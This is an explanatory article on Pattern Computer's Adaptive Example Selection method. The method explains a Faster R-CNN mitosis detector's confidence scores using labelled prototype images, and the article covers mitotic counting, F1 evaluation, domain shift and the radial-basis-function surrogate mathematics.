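# Adaptive Example Selection: Pattern Computer's method for explaining AI mitosis detection

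## The paper, its authors and the task of counting dividing cells

Adaptive Example Selection (AES) is a method for explaining the output of a neural network that searches images of tumour tissue for dividing cells. After the network classifies a cell, AES retrieves a few real, expert-labelled images of other cells and shows them beside it. Some of these images support the classification and some contradict it. AES is intended for pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples.

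Mita Banik, Ken Kreutz-Delgado, Ishan Mohanty, James B. Brown and Nidhi Singh present the method in *Adaptive example selection for prototype based explainable mitosis detection in digital pathology* (2026), published in Scientific Reports. Their central claim is that a small set of labelled images, which they call prototypes, is enough to closely approximate the network's confidence, a number that varies with the image of the cell, for inputs near the cell in question. If that is right, a pathologist who looks at the prototypes gets a fair picture of why the network was sure or unsure.

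### From preprint to journal paper

Pattern Computer, a company in Redmond, Washington, developed AES. The company works mostly on drug discovery and diagnostics rather than on explaining neural networks. Its main tool is proprietary software called the Pattern Discovery Engine, which the company says finds complex patterns in data with very many variables. In *Pattern Discovers New microRNA Drug For Treatment Of Glioblastoma Cancer* (2026), for example, it announced a candidate drug for an aggressive brain cancer, with plans for testing it still under evaluation. The company also lists partners in veterinary medicine, aircraft manufacturing and equity trading.

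The company distinguishes its engine from neural networks. Its chief executive, Mark Anderson, told the magazine Seattle Business, in *chaos to cure*, that neural networks are "a sidebar for us, not the whole show". In *Pattern to Host Advanced AI Day at FiRe 2026 Conference* (2026), he credits the engine with equations that give "exact and accurate explainability". AES gives approximate explanations of a conventional neural network, so the engine's record is not evidence about AES. The Seattle Business profile also credits the company with the first explainable AI for neural networks, which is wrong, since computer scientists were publishing methods for explaining image classifiers by 2013.

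AES first appeared in March 2025 as a preprint, *Adaptive Example Selection*, on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. On 12 March the company followed with a press release, *Pattern Unveils Adaptive Example Selection (AES) Framework to Revolutionize Medical AI Interpretability* (2025). The release is much bolder than the preprint's abstract. In it the company describes AES as a way to improve diagnostic accuracy, suitable for detecting tumours, classifying organs and identifying rare diseases, and useful in industries outside medicine. Neither the preprint's abstract nor the journal's contains a result for any task except finding dividing cells, and neither mentions a trial with pathologists. The accuracy claim also seems odd, because an explanation doesn't change the network's output. Any gain would have to come from pathologists reading the explanation and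 overruling or resetting the network in the right cases.

The journal paper is dated 2026, but its exact publication date is slightly uncertain. A University of Pittsburgh publications page last updated on 19 February 2026 lists it under Scientific Reports, so it was very probably published before March. Any March 2026 date may refer to the final version or to an announcement.

The description of the method changed between the two versions. According to the abstract of *Adaptive Example Selection*, the method shows the pathologist a small set of images of dividing (mitotic) cells. Taken literally, this would let a pathologist judge how much a new cell looks like known dividing cells, but not whether it looks even more like something else. In the journal version, Banik and colleagues retrieve both supporting and contradicting prototypes, and they describe how similarity to mitotic and non-mitotic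 examples together affects the network's confidence. This is probably the most useful addition in the revision, because the usual error in this task is mistaking some other dark cell for a dividing one.

The journal abstract also contains numbers, which the preprint's did not. It gives a figure for fidelity, meaning how closely the approximation reproduces the network's output, and an F1 score of 0.84 for the network itself on skin tumours from dogs. It no longer mentions Decision Boundary-based Analysis, the preprint's name for its way of fitting a simple function to the network's confidence. It also omits the controls that let clinicians adjust the threshold for calling a cell mitotic and choose prototypes themselves. Letting clinicians choose prototypes is hard to reconcile with the central claim. If the prototypes are the images that best reproduce the network's confidence, a pathologist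 who replaces one may get a worse account of the network, unless the software refits the function to the new choice.

### What pathologists count, and why their counts differ

Body cells multiply by mitosis. A cell that has copied its DNA packs the copies into compact chromosomes, lines these up across its middle, pulls the two sets apart and splits in two. Fast-growing tumours contain more dividing cells, and for decades pathologists have used the count as a sign of how aggressive a cancer is.

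To see them, a laboratory fixes the tissue in formalin, embeds it in paraffin wax, cuts a very thin section and stains it with two dyes. Haematoxylin colours the DNA-rich nucleus blue or purple, and eosin colours most of the rest pink. Tightly packed chromosomes take up a lot of haematoxylin, so a dividing cell has a dark clump where its nucleus used to be. Pathologists use the term "mitotic figure" for a cell seen dividing. The clump is an irregular ball at first, then a bar when the chromosomes line up, then two parallel bars as they separate. These shapes differ enough that Ivan, Hirling and colleagues (2026) published a dataset with separate labels for the phases, described in *A Subphase-Labeled Mitotic Dataset for AI-powered Cell Division Analysis*. A method that explains by resemblance therefore can't use a single typical example to represent the whole class.

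Software works on a whole-slide image, a high-resolution scan of the entire glass slide. In *Applicability of mitotic figure counting by deep learning* (2026), Kalsnes, Isaksen and colleagues trained their network on scans at 0.25 micrometres per pixel. At that scale, one square millimetre of tissue covers 16 million pixels, and a cell 15 micrometres across is about 60 pixels wide. Their software divides the tumour image into square tiles of 1,024 pixels a side and searches each tile in turn.

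The mitotic count is the number of mitotic figures in a set area of tumour. According to Kalsnes and colleagues, pathologists assessing breast cancer routinely count by eye in ten high-power fields. Each field is the circle of tissue visible through the microscope at high magnification, and ten cover roughly one to three square millimetres, depending on the microscope. The pathologist is supposed to place the fields in the hotspot, where division is most frequent, and then converts the count into a score of 1, 2 or 3.

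That score is one of three in the Nottingham grading system, also named after the pathologists Elston and Ellis. The other two are for how much of the tumour still forms gland-like tubules and how abnormal its nuclei look. A total of 3 to 5 makes the tumour grade 1, 6 or 7 makes it grade 2, and 8 or 9 makes it grade 3. A tumour that scores 3 for tubules and 2 for nuclei is therefore grade 2 if its mitotic score is 2 and grade 3 if its mitotic score is 3, a difference that can affect the decision about chemotherapy. When the count of dividing cells is near a cut-off, a handful of cells can be enough to change the mitotic score.

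Kalsnes and colleagues used their network to count mitotic figures in 14,571 samples from 13 groups of patients with seven types of cancer, following an analysis plan they had fixed in advance. Patients with more mitotic figures per square millimetre fared significantly worse in every type except colorectal cancer.

Counting is nonetheless tedious and time-consuming, and results vary widely between pathologists, according to *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology* (2025). Much of the variation comes from the choice of area. The same study cites Rakha and colleagues, who traced differences between observers to the hotspots they had picked. Nobody can inspect a whole tumour at the magnification needed to see mitotic figures, so two careful pathologists may well count in different places.

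The mitotic count depends on where in the tumour it is taken. In one of the breast cancer groups that Kalsnes and colleagues studied, the median was 7.5 mitotic figures per square millimetre when their software reported the densest region of two square millimetres, and 2.8 when the same network averaged over the whole tumour in the same patients. The two measures predicted patients' outcomes about equally well, and so did the manual counts, as long as the researchers treated the count as a continuous number. The choice of area seems to matter less for ranking patients than for grading, which uses fixed cut-offs.

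Experts also sometimes disagree about a cell because other things can look like cell division. Dying cells shrink, and their nuclei condense into dark lumps. Some tumour nuclei stain very darkly without dividing, and crushed cells or specks of dye can pass for chromosomes. A poorly focused scan makes all this worse. The organisers of the challenge that supplied the training images for Kalsnes and colleagues therefore used the consensus of three pathologists as the label, which is a sensible standard but still rests on opinion.

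These two problems need different remedies. Software that searches the entire tumour, or applies one fixed rule to find the hotspot, removes the observer's choice of area. AES works on one cell at a time, so it can help only with deciding whether a particular dark object is a mitotic figure.

### Scores, thresholds and F1

A network that looks for mitotic figures, here called the detector, marks candidate cells and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a mitotic figure. A threshold then turns scores into decisions. Kalsnes and colleagues, for example, average the scores of five networks and discard every candidate whose average is below 0.4. Under that rule, a cell with 0.41 and a cell with 0.98 each add one to the count, so the count loses a difference that would surely interest a pathologist. Banik and colleagues set out to explain the score rather than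 the final yes-or-no decision.

Researchers judge a detector by comparing its decisions with the experts' labels, using two proportions. Precision is the share of the detector's finds that are real mitotic figures. Recall is the share of the real mitotic figures that the detector finds. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, because the detector then reports fewer cells and is surer of each. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

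F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A detector with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 would have an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 score of only 0.18.

Suppose a slide contains 100 mitotic figures, and a detector finds 84 of them but also marks 16 cells that are not dividing. Of the 100 cells it marked, 84 are right, so precision is 84/100 = 0.84. It found 84 of the 100 mitotic figures, so recall is also 0.84, and so is F1. These measures deliberately exclude the cells that the detector correctly leaves unmarked, because if the slide holds 100,000 cells, a useless program that never marks anything would still classify 99.9% of them correctly.

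In this example the detector's count of 100 is exactly correct because its 16 misses and 16 false alarms cancel out. Another detector might find 95 of the 100 and add 31 false ones, which gives the same F1 score of 0.84 but a count of 126. Detectors with the same F1 score can therefore have different counting errors, and a correct count does not mean that the detector has found the right cells. On slides from another laboratory, with a different scanner or a heavier stain, false alarms may rise while misses stay the same, so the errors would no longer cancel out, and the total alone would not show this.

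This is the main reason a pathologist might want an explanation for each detection as well as a count. With the marked cells on screen, a pathologist can strike out the false ones, and an explanation might help with those that are hard to judge. It might also show that a detector is right for bad reasons. *Interpretable multiple instance learning for hematologic diagnosis from peripheral blood smears*, on AI that diagnoses blood disorders, argues that physicians should be able to tell quickly whether a model relies on sound biology or on spurious correlations. In mitosis detection, the spurious correlation could be with a cell's overall darkness. If the prototypes that support a detection have little in common with the new cell except a heavy stain, the pathologist has grounds to distrust the detection.

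A trained pathologist can usually judge a mitotic figure in seconds just by looking at it. A slide may contain hundreds of detections, so reading several extra images for each would take back much of the time the detector saved. For a clear bar of chromosomes with a score of 0.98, the prototypes add almost nothing. They are more likely to be worth the time for candidates near the threshold, where experts also disagree and where seeing a labelled dying cell next to a labelled dividing one gives the pathologist something to compare.

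## How the detector finds mitotic figures, and how accurate it is

AES explains confidence scores from a Faster R-CNN, a neural network that finds objects in an image and draws a box around each one. One part proposes regions that may contain an object, and another classifies each region. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, do both at once. *Automated mitosis detection in stained histopathological images using Faster R-CNN* (García-Salmerón, García and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs on tumour images. Its Faster R-CNN usually had the higher F1 score, but the one-stage networks were faster and had better average precision, which covers all confidence thresholds instead of one.

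Banik and colleagues call their detector robust, but their abstract gives few details. A standard Faster R-CNN works as follows, though theirs may differ in places.

### From an image tile to a confidence score

The network searches the whole-slide image one tile at a time. *Scalable and Efficient Deep Learning-Based Pipeline for Mitotic Detection and Analysis* (Qi, LaBella and colleagues, 2026) uses tiles of 640 pixels a side, each overlapping its neighbours by 128 pixels. The overlap is about twice the width of a dividing cell, so a cell split by the edge of one tile appears whole in the next.

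The backbone, the first part of the network, turns the tile into feature maps, which are coarse grids where each position holds a list of numbers describing the tissue around it. ResNet-50, a backbone with 50 layers, ends in a map with one position for every 32 pixels along each side of the tile. A 640-pixel tile shrinks to 20 by 20 positions, and a bar of chromosomes 12 pixels thick takes up less than half the width of one position. *Performance comparison of YOLO, Faster R-CNN, and HRNet architectures*, a study of software that checks whether bull sperm are alive, gives this loss of detail as one possible reason why Faster R-CNN did badly on small sperm heads.

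The usual remedy is a feature pyramid, which combines the coarse maps with finer ones from earlier layers. *A Facile Method Based on Faster R‑CNN for Cell Detection* uses a ResNet-50 backbone with a feature pyramid to find cells in microfluidic devices. García-Salmerón and colleagues used the same combination for mitotic figures, and so did Qi and colleagues for the Faster R-CNN they tested. Banik and colleagues may well have too, but their abstract does not name the backbone.

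Next comes the region proposal network. At each position of the feature maps it considers several anchors, which are boxes of preset sizes and shapes. It gives every anchor a score for containing any object at all, along with four numbers for shifting and resizing it. To learn this, it needs a measure of how well an anchor matches a box around a labelled cell. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU):

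IoU = area the two boxes share / total area they cover together

Ren and colleagues, who devised Faster R-CNN, treated an anchor as containing an object if its IoU with a labelled box was above 0.7, and as background if it was below 0.3. They left anchors between those values out of training. Anchor size therefore matters for something as small as a cell. If the labelled box is 50 pixels square and the anchor is 64 pixels square, their IoU is only 2,500/4,096 = 0.61 even when they are perfectly centred. For such cases, Ren and colleagues also counted the anchor that best matched a labelled box as containing an object, whatever its IoU. Developers can also add anchors closer to the size of a cell.

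The proposals with the highest scores go on to classification. For each of them, the network cuts the corresponding patch out of the feature maps, resamples it to a fixed size and condenses it into a single feature vector. From that vector it computes a raw score for each class. With two classes, mitotic figure and background, the standard formula for the confidence score is

p = exp(z_m) / (exp(z_m) + exp(z_b))

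where z_m is the raw score for a mitotic figure and z_b the raw score for background. If z_m is 2 and z_b is 0, then p is 0.88. The result looks like a probability, but nothing in the formula guarantees that 88% of the cells with this score are really dividing. Some developers add a further class for lookalikes, which changes the denominator. The abstract does not say whether Banik and colleagues did.

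The same feature vector also yields four corrections to the box. Two of them move its centre in proportion to its size, and two rescale its width and height:

new centre = old centre + old width × t_x

new width = old width × exp(t_w)

For a proposal 64 pixels wide, a t_x of 0.05 moves the centre by about 3 pixels, and a t_w of −0.25 shrinks the width to about 50 pixels. The vertical corrections work the same way.

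Several proposals usually end up on the same cell, so the software must remove duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. Two boxes 50 pixels square, one shifted 10 pixels sideways from the other, have an IoU of 2,000/3,000 = 0.67, so a typical limit of 0.5 would remove the one with the lower score. Qi and colleagues also use this step to merge detections from the strips where tiles overlap. In the sperm study, the researchers suspect that it deleted real cells lying close together. It can also leave duplicates. In a tumour, a cell late in division shows two separate dark bars, and if the network puts a box on each, the boxes may overlap too little for the software to remove either, so it counts one division as two.

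AES explains only a candidate's confidence score, not the position of its box, the choice of regions or the removal of duplicates. A pathologist could use it to see why a cell scored 0.45, just below the threshold, but not why the network never proposed the mitotic figure beside it. This limits AES as a check on missed cells, because a cell that was never proposed has no score to explain unless someone passes its region to the classifier by hand.

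### The labelled images behind the detector

Banik and colleagues name only one dataset in their abstract, the Canine Cutaneous Mast Cell Tumor dataset. Mast cells are immune cells best known for their role in allergies, and mast cell tumours are among the most common skin cancers in dogs. The public dataset of that name has 32 whole-slide images with about 44,880 labelled mitotic figures. MIDOG++, a public collection that many developers use for training, also contains mast cell tumours from dogs, so it is slightly unclear which of the two Banik and colleagues mean.

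MIDOG++ grew out of the MItosis DOmain Generalization (MIDOG) challenges, public competitions in which organisers score teams' detectors on hidden images. It covers 503 tumours of seven types. The human ones are breast cancer, neuroendocrine tumour and melanoma, and the canine ones are lung cancer, lymphoma, mast cell tumour and soft tissue sarcoma. García-Salmerón and colleagues report that the images come from five scanners and carry labels for 11,937 mitotic figures and 14,351 imposters, cells that resemble mitotic figures. Two pathologists labelled each cell independently, and a third settled disagreements.

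The mast cell dataset has about 1,400 mitotic figures per slide, and MIDOG++ has about 24 per tumour. A network trained on the mast cell slides is therefore trained on many dividing cells, but from at most 32 dogs. If developers assign tiles to training and testing at random, cells from one dog's tumour, with the same stain and scanner settings, end up in both sets, and the test becomes too easy. Qi and colleagues avoid this by using the official MIDOG++ split of 392 slides for training and 111 for testing, which keeps all tiles from a slide in the same set. Banik and colleagues do not give their split in the abstract, and this is probably the missing detail that matters most for interpreting their F1 score.

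Mitotic figures are rare and most tiles contain none, so developers also have to choose which tiles to use for training. Qi and colleagues cut new tiles in every round of training, some around labelled mitotic figures and some from areas without any, so that the same cell appears in different positions. They also flip, rotate and blur the tiles and vary the strength of the dyes. The abstract of the AES paper mentions no such augmentation, although almost every recent detector uses some.

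AES also takes its prototypes from labelled images, and the imposters in a set like MIDOG++ could supply the contradicting ones. How far a pathologist can rely on these prototypes depends on the labels. The organisers of the 2025 MIDOG challenge measured how well their first two pathologists agreed on candidate cells (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026, *Mitosis Detection in the Wild*). Cohen's kappa was only 0.48, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the first pathologist could consult a second stain of the same tissue, with an antibody that marks dividing cells, while the other saw only the ordinary haematoxylin and eosin image. Even so, a prototype labelled "mitotic" may be a cell on which experts split two to one, and the pathologist looking at it should be able to find that out.

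### Domain shift, and what dogs can show about people

Detectors often do worse on images unlike those in their training set. Researchers call this difference domain shift, and in pathology it can come from the scanner, the staining laboratory, the tumour type or the species. For example, a network may have learned to rely on a particular shade of purple, even though a human expert hardly notices that one laboratory's slides are a little more purple than another's.

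Colour is the easiest part to correct. García-Salmerón and colleagues treat the image as light passing through two dyes. Software separates each image into a stain matrix S, which holds the colours of the two dyes, and a concentration matrix C, which holds the amount of each dye at every pixel. They then create altered training images with the formula

Î = I₀ exp(−S(αC + β))

where Î is the new image and I₀ the intensity of the incoming light. They draw α at random between 0.75 and 1.25 and β between −0.2 and 0.2. Take a pixel where the dye lets through exp(−1), or 37%, of the light. With β at zero, an α of 1.25 darkens it to 29% and an α of 0.75 lightens it to 47%. The shape of the cell stays the same, so the network learns that moderate changes in stain do not matter. By replacing S with the stain matrix of one reference slide, they also give all images the same dye colours.

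Researchers tested how well a Faster R-CNN generalises across tumour types by training it on one type in MIDOG++, then on six, and testing it on all seven each time. In the second experiment, only the score on the omitted type measures performance on an unfamiliar tumour. The researchers found that the stain methods improved generalisation but slowed training. They also stress that the number of mitotic figures matters, which is plausible because some tumours supply far fewer examples than others.

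Colour correction cannot remove differences in the tissue itself, such as the small dark nuclei of immune cells in an inflamed tumour or the shrunken nuclei in a tumour with much dead tissue. In the 2025 MIDOG challenge, the median F1 score across teams ranged from 0.444 for human glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, to 0.808 for canine hemangiosarcoma, a cancer of blood vessel cells. This range was far larger than the gap between the best and the average team.

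The highest score was for a dog tumour and the lowest for a human one, glioblastoma, but species may not explain the difference. The glioblastoma slides came from a different laboratory and scanner, had about twice the resolution of the others, and contained very few mitotic figures, any of which could have lowered the score. *Recent Advances in Automated Mitosis Detection in Digital Pathology*, a systematic review by Albahri, Kukuk and colleagues (2026), describes a detector that Topuz and colleagues trained on both human and canine tumours and then tested on tumour types it had not seen. Its F1 score was 0.783 on human melanoma and 0.759 on canine soft tissue sarcoma, which suggests that species matters less than one might expect.

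Cell division looks much the same in dogs and people, so an F1 score of 0.84 on dogs is fair evidence that the network can recognise condensed chromosomes. It is weak evidence about false alarms in human tumours, because those depend on what else is in the tissue. A mast cell tumour has few of the glands and ducts that fill a breast cancer slide, and it often contains eosinophils, immune cells that are much less common in most breast cancers. An F1 score on any species also doesn't show whether the counts predict how patients fare. Kalsnes and colleagues studied that question in people, using a Mask R-CNN, a close relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. They compared versions of their network by how well the counts predicted survival, not by F1. Their success makes it likely that a Faster R-CNN could do the same in human cancers, but it isn't evidence about whether this detector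 would.

Banik and colleagues claim "strong cross-tumor performance" and give a score of 0.84 as an example. That score is for one tumour type, so it cannot show how the detector performs across types. The scores for other tumours are probably lower, because authors tend to put favourable results in the abstract.

### Where a score of 0.84 stands

A score of 0.84 on the mast cell slides is good but not unusual. Albahri and colleagues found one earlier study with an F1 score of 0.832 on that dataset, from a detector tested on a held-out part of the data. Two other groups trained their detectors on different data and tested them on the mast cell slides, where they scored 0.83 and 0.72. If Banik and colleagues trained on mast cell tumours, the 0.83 from a detector trained on other data is arguably more impressive, because that detector had the harder task. The dataset has only 32 slides, so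 a difference of 0.01 could easily come from which slides landed in the test set.

Ranking detectors by F1 is unreliable more generally, as a review by Albahri and colleagues shows. They reviewed 60 studies of detection methods from 2018 to 2025, 59 of which reported F1. In 42 studies, the researchers tested the detector on a data split they had made themselves. Nine studies included a test on a separate dataset, and only two deliberately kept a whole domain, such as a scanner or a laboratory, out of training. The reviewers rated 50 studies at high risk of bias and none at low risk, most often because of how the researchers had developed and evaluated the detector.

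Their clearest example is a breast cancer dataset from a 2014 competition. The organisers did not release the test labels, so later researchers made their own splits of the public part. F1 scores in 23 such studies ranged from 0.437 to 0.96. Three detectors trained elsewhere scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on the same dataset. DeepMitosis scored 0.437, but it had scored 0.832 on the official test of a similar 2012 competition, so either score alone would give a very wrong idea of how good it was.

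Studies can also differ in what they score. Qi and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.85 for the part of their software that sorts small crops, each centred on a candidate cell, into mitotic figures and lookalikes. This is easier than searching a slide, because the score does not count mitotic figures that the search missed. The 0.01 difference between this score and the AES detector's therefore does not show that their software is more accurate.

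The 2025 MIDOG challenge avoids many of these problems. Each team submitted its software once, and the organisers ran it on images no team had seen, from 122 human, canine and feline tumours of 12 types. A detection counted as correct if it lay within 7.5 micrometres (about the width of a nucleus) of a labelled mitotic figure, and any second detection of the same figure counted as a false alarm. Earlier challenges had tested new scanners (2021) and new tumour types (2022), but only in hotspots experts had picked. In 2025 the organisers added randomly chosen regions and regions a pathologist had picked because they were full of imposters, folds or blur.

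The best team reached an F1 score of 0.740, and the average was 0.685. A plain one-stage detector that the organisers supplied as a starting point scored 0.688, level with tenth place. No ranked team used a Faster R-CNN, and YOLO was the most popular choice. Qi and colleagues also preferred YOLO because it needed far less computation than Faster R-CNN for similar accuracy.

We can't tell from this whether the AES detector, which scored 0.84, would have won the challenge or is really much worse than its score suggests. The sixth-placed team's F1 scores give an idea of how far scores usually drop between a team's own tests and the final test. The team scored between 0.78 and 0.84 in cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest. It then scored 0.81 on the challenge's small preliminary test, which contained only hotspots, and 0.700 on the final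 test. The AES detector's score might well fall by a similar amount, but Banik and colleagues report no challenge result in their abstract.

Most of the difficulty in the final test came from the new kinds of region, as the averages that Aubreville and colleagues report for all teams show:

| Region | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | 0.805 | 0.682 | 0.735 |
| Random | 0.614 | 0.685 | 0.638 |
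| Rich in imposters | 0.400 | 0.662 | 0.479 |

The detectors find about two thirds of the mitotic figures (their recall) in every type of region, but 60% of their detections are wrong in regions rich in imposters, compared with about 20% in hotspots. Aubreville and colleagues describe this as a 208% increase in the false positive rate. That figure is the rise in the share of detections that are false, not in the number of false alarms per square millimetre. The imposter regions also contain the fewest mitotic figures, which would raise that share even if false alarms were no more frequent there.

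Suppose a hotspot has 100 mitotic figures, and a detector finds 68 of them and adds 17 false alarms. Its precision is 0.80 and its F1 score 0.74. In an area of the same size with only 25 mitotic figures, if it again finds 68% of them (17) and adds 17 false alarms, its precision drops to 0.50 and its F1 to 0.58, although the detector is as good as before. Some of the fall in the table must come from this effect and the rest from the imposters. The same effect probably explains part of the poor result on glioblastoma, which has only 36 mitotic figures in the test set, compared with 657 for feline lymphoma. A detector with a high F1 score on a tumour with many dividing cells will therefore score lower on one with few, even if nothing else changes.

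Aubreville and colleagues advise against running current detectors on whole slides unless someone has validated them on more than hotspots. They found no significant correlation between a team's score in hotspots and its score in regions rich in imposters, although with only 14 ranked teams they could have missed a moderate one. So a good hotspot score is weak evidence of accuracy on the rest of the slide. Checking detections in regions rich in imposters is also laborious, because at a precision of 0.40 a pathologist would have to reject three for every two that are right.

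## How a few example images are used to approximate the detector's confidence

After the detector scores a candidate cell, AES compares the cell's feature vector, the list of numbers from which the detector computed the score, with the feature vectors of cells that experts have already labelled. It selects a few of those labelled cells, fits a simple function that estimates the score from how much the new cell resembles each of them, and displays their images beside that of the new cell. *Adaptive Example Selection* calls this fitting step Decision Boundary-based Analysis. The step uses a radial basis function (RBF) approximator. The value of an RBF depends only on the distance from a centre point, and in AES the centres are presumably the selected cells.

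The abstracts of the preprint and the journal paper don't give the formula, the selection rule, the number of images or a worked example. But RBF approximation is decades old, and its standard form shows how a few images could account for a confidence score and where this could go wrong.

### Measuring resemblance

Comparing cells pixel by pixel would work badly, because turning a bar of chromosomes by 90 degrees changes most of the pixels but not the kind of cell. The cell's feature vector should change much less, because a well-trained network gives such cells similar scores whichever way they lie. Other prototype methods also compare feature vectors. Vasconcellos, Tavora and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable prototype-based image classification using adaptive feature extractors in medical images*, use a network to turn each image into a feature vector and then measure its similarity to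 their prototypes.

The usual measure is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers:

d = √((x₁ − p₁)² + (x₂ − p₂)² + …)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers for the new cell and p₁, p₂ and so on are those for the labelled one. If the lists had only three numbers each, say (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), the differences would be 0.3, 0.4 and 0, and the distance would be 0.5. Real feature vectors often have a thousand numbers or more, but the calculation is the same.

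A small distance means that the network represents two cells similarly, but they may not look alike to a pathologist. Two cells might be close because both come from slightly blurred scans. If AES shows a prototype that looks nothing like the new cell, the pathologist can't easily tell whether the prototype was poorly chosen or the network relies on something irrelevant.

The results also depend heavily on which layer of the network supplies the feature vector. Early layers keep a lot of detail about colour and texture. The last layers discard most information that doesn't affect the score, so cells scored with high confidence may cluster together whatever they look like. Distances from a very late layer could therefore predict the score well, but the prototypes would be little more than other cells with the same score. An earlier layer would give more informative prototypes, but the function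 would probably be harder to fit.

AES chooses its examples from a pool of labelled cells. If the developers used MIDOG++, the pool would contain about 26,000 mitotic figures and imposters. The software could show each cell's expert label alongside the network's score. A cell that experts labelled as mitotic but the network scored at 0.2 would be a very informative prototype, because it would show the pathologist a similar case that the network got wrong. Such cells will be scarce if the network was trained on the images in the pool, since networks usually fit their training images better than new ones.

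### From distances to an estimated score

Each possible feature vector has a confidence score, and mathematicians can treat these scores as heights over a landscape. Banik and colleagues call this landscape the confidence surface. As a whole it is far too complicated to describe with a few images, but the part around one cell may be fairly smooth, and AES only has to imitate that part. It does this with a surrogate, a simpler function fitted to the network's output. In the standard RBF form, the surrogate is

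estimated confidence = b + Σ wᵢ exp(−dᵢ² / 2s²)

Here b is the baseline estimate for a cell far from every prototype. The Σ adds up one term for each prototype, where dᵢ is the distance from the new cell to prototype i and wᵢ is that prototype's weight, which can be positive or negative. The width s sets how quickly a prototype's influence fades with distance. The exponential is 1 when the distance is zero, 0.61 when it equals s, 0.14 at twice s and 0.01 at three times s. A prototype raises the surrogate's estimate for nearby cells if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative.

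This formula has many small variations. *Damage Localization and Sensor Layout Optimization for In-Service Reinforced Concrete Columns* gives each centre its own width. *A comparative analysis of multi-level computer-assisted decision making systems for traumatic injuries* uses the distance in the exponent instead of its square, so influence drops off faster close to the centre. Anyone recomputing an AES explanation would need to know which version the software uses.

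The second of these works also states the usual way of finding the weights, least squares. The software takes a number of inputs near the case, asks the network for its score on each, and chooses the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (network's score − estimated confidence)²

The approximation does not use the expert labels. Its weights follow the network's scores, so a labelled mitotic figure gets a positive weight only if the network also tends to score similar cells highly. This is right for a method that explains the network, but it means that "contradicting" is not the same as "not mitotic". A prototype is contradicting if its resemblance to the case counts against the network's judgement. If the network judges that a cell is not dividing, a labelled dying cell would normally support that judgement and a labelled mitotic figure would contradict it.

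In this invented example, b is 0.5, s is 1, and AES has selected four prototypes. The first two are mitotic figures with weights of +0.40 and +0.30. The third is a dying cell with a weight of −0.35, and the fourth is a dark, non-dividing nucleus with a weight of −0.20. The table applies the formula to two new cells, A and B.

| Prototype | Weight | Distance to A | Contribution for A | Distance to B | Contribution for B |
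|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mitotic | +0.40 | 0.5 | +0.353 | 1.5 | +0.130 |
| 2, mitotic | +0.30 | 1.0 | +0.182 | 1.5 | +0.097 |
| 3, dying | −0.35 | 1.5 | −0.114 | 0.5 | −0.309 |
| 4, dark nucleus | −0.20 | 2.0 | −0.027 | 1.0 | −0.121 |
| Baseline | | | 0.500 | | 0.500 |
| **Estimated confidence** | | | **0.894** | | **0.297** |

With a threshold of 0.5, A counts as a mitotic figure and B does not. Prototype 1 has the largest weight, but for B it contributes less than half as much as prototype 3, the dying cell, which is much closer to B. If the display ranks its images, it should rank them by contribution, not weight. In practice, AES would probably choose different prototypes for A and B and fit a new function to each, since Banik and colleagues describe the explanations as specific to the case.

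The same formula gives the surrogate's decision boundary, the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold. Suppose there were only prototypes 1 and 3, a mitotic figure and a dying cell, and they were 2 units apart. If their weights were equal and opposite, their contributions would cancel halfway between them, and every cell closer to the mitotic figure would score above 0.5. With weights of +0.40 and −0.35, the boundary crosses the line between them 1.07 units from the mitotic figure and 0.93 from the dying cell. The name Decision Boundary-based Analysis presumably refers to this boundary. Nobody can picture a boundary in a thousand dimensions, but people can compare how much a cell looks like this mitotic figure with how much it looks like that dying cell.

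The baseline b is 0.5 in the example, but a least-squares fit can give it another value. Around a clear mitotic figure, nearly all the neighbouring inputs may score about 0.95. A surrogate with b = 0.95 and all its weights near zero would then fit almost perfectly, but the prototypes would explain nothing. Developers can prevent this by fixing b in advance.

A plain weighted sum can also leave the range from 0 to 1. If prototypes 1 and 2 were nearly identical and a new cell lay very close to both, the estimate could reach 1.2, which makes no sense as a confidence score. The standard remedy is to pass the sum through a logistic function, which squeezes any number into that range:

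estimated confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wᵢ exp(−dᵢ² / 2s²))))

The contributions then no longer add up directly to the score. A contribution of +1 raises a score of 0.5 to 0.73, but a score of 0.95 only to 0.98. This version would be harder for a pathologist to check by hand, but it matches how a two-class detector computes its score. It is unclear from the abstracts which version AES uses.

### Choosing a few images out of thousands

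Banik and colleagues retrieve both supporting and contradicting prototypes, so they must either search each class separately or choose images by something other than distance alone. The simplest rule would be to show the labelled cells closest to the case, but for a clear mitotic figure these would probably all be mitotic figures, and several might look almost the same.

One alternative is to choose the set that gives the best fit. Trying every set is impractical, because a pool of only 1,000 cells contains about 41 billion sets of four. Greedy selection is a common shortcut. The software tries each cell in the pool as the only prototype and keeps the one that gives the smallest error. It then tries each remaining cell as a second prototype, refits the weights, keeps the best, and continues until the error is small enough or the set reaches a maximum size. Choosing four prototypes this way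 takes 3,994 fits. The result may not be the best set, because the software never removes the first prototype, even if two later ones have made it redundant.

Penalised regression starts with all the candidates at once and adds a charge for using them. The software minimises

Σ (network's score − estimated confidence)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

where |wᵢ| is the size of a weight regardless of its sign, and λ sets how heavy the charge is. A prototype that improves the fit only slightly isn't worth its charge, so its weight goes to exactly zero and it drops out. In the simplest case, where the candidates don't overlap, the charge takes the same amount off every weight. If that amount is 0.10, weights of 0.40, −0.35, 0.06 and −0.03 become 0.30, −0.25, 0 and 0, and two prototypes remain.

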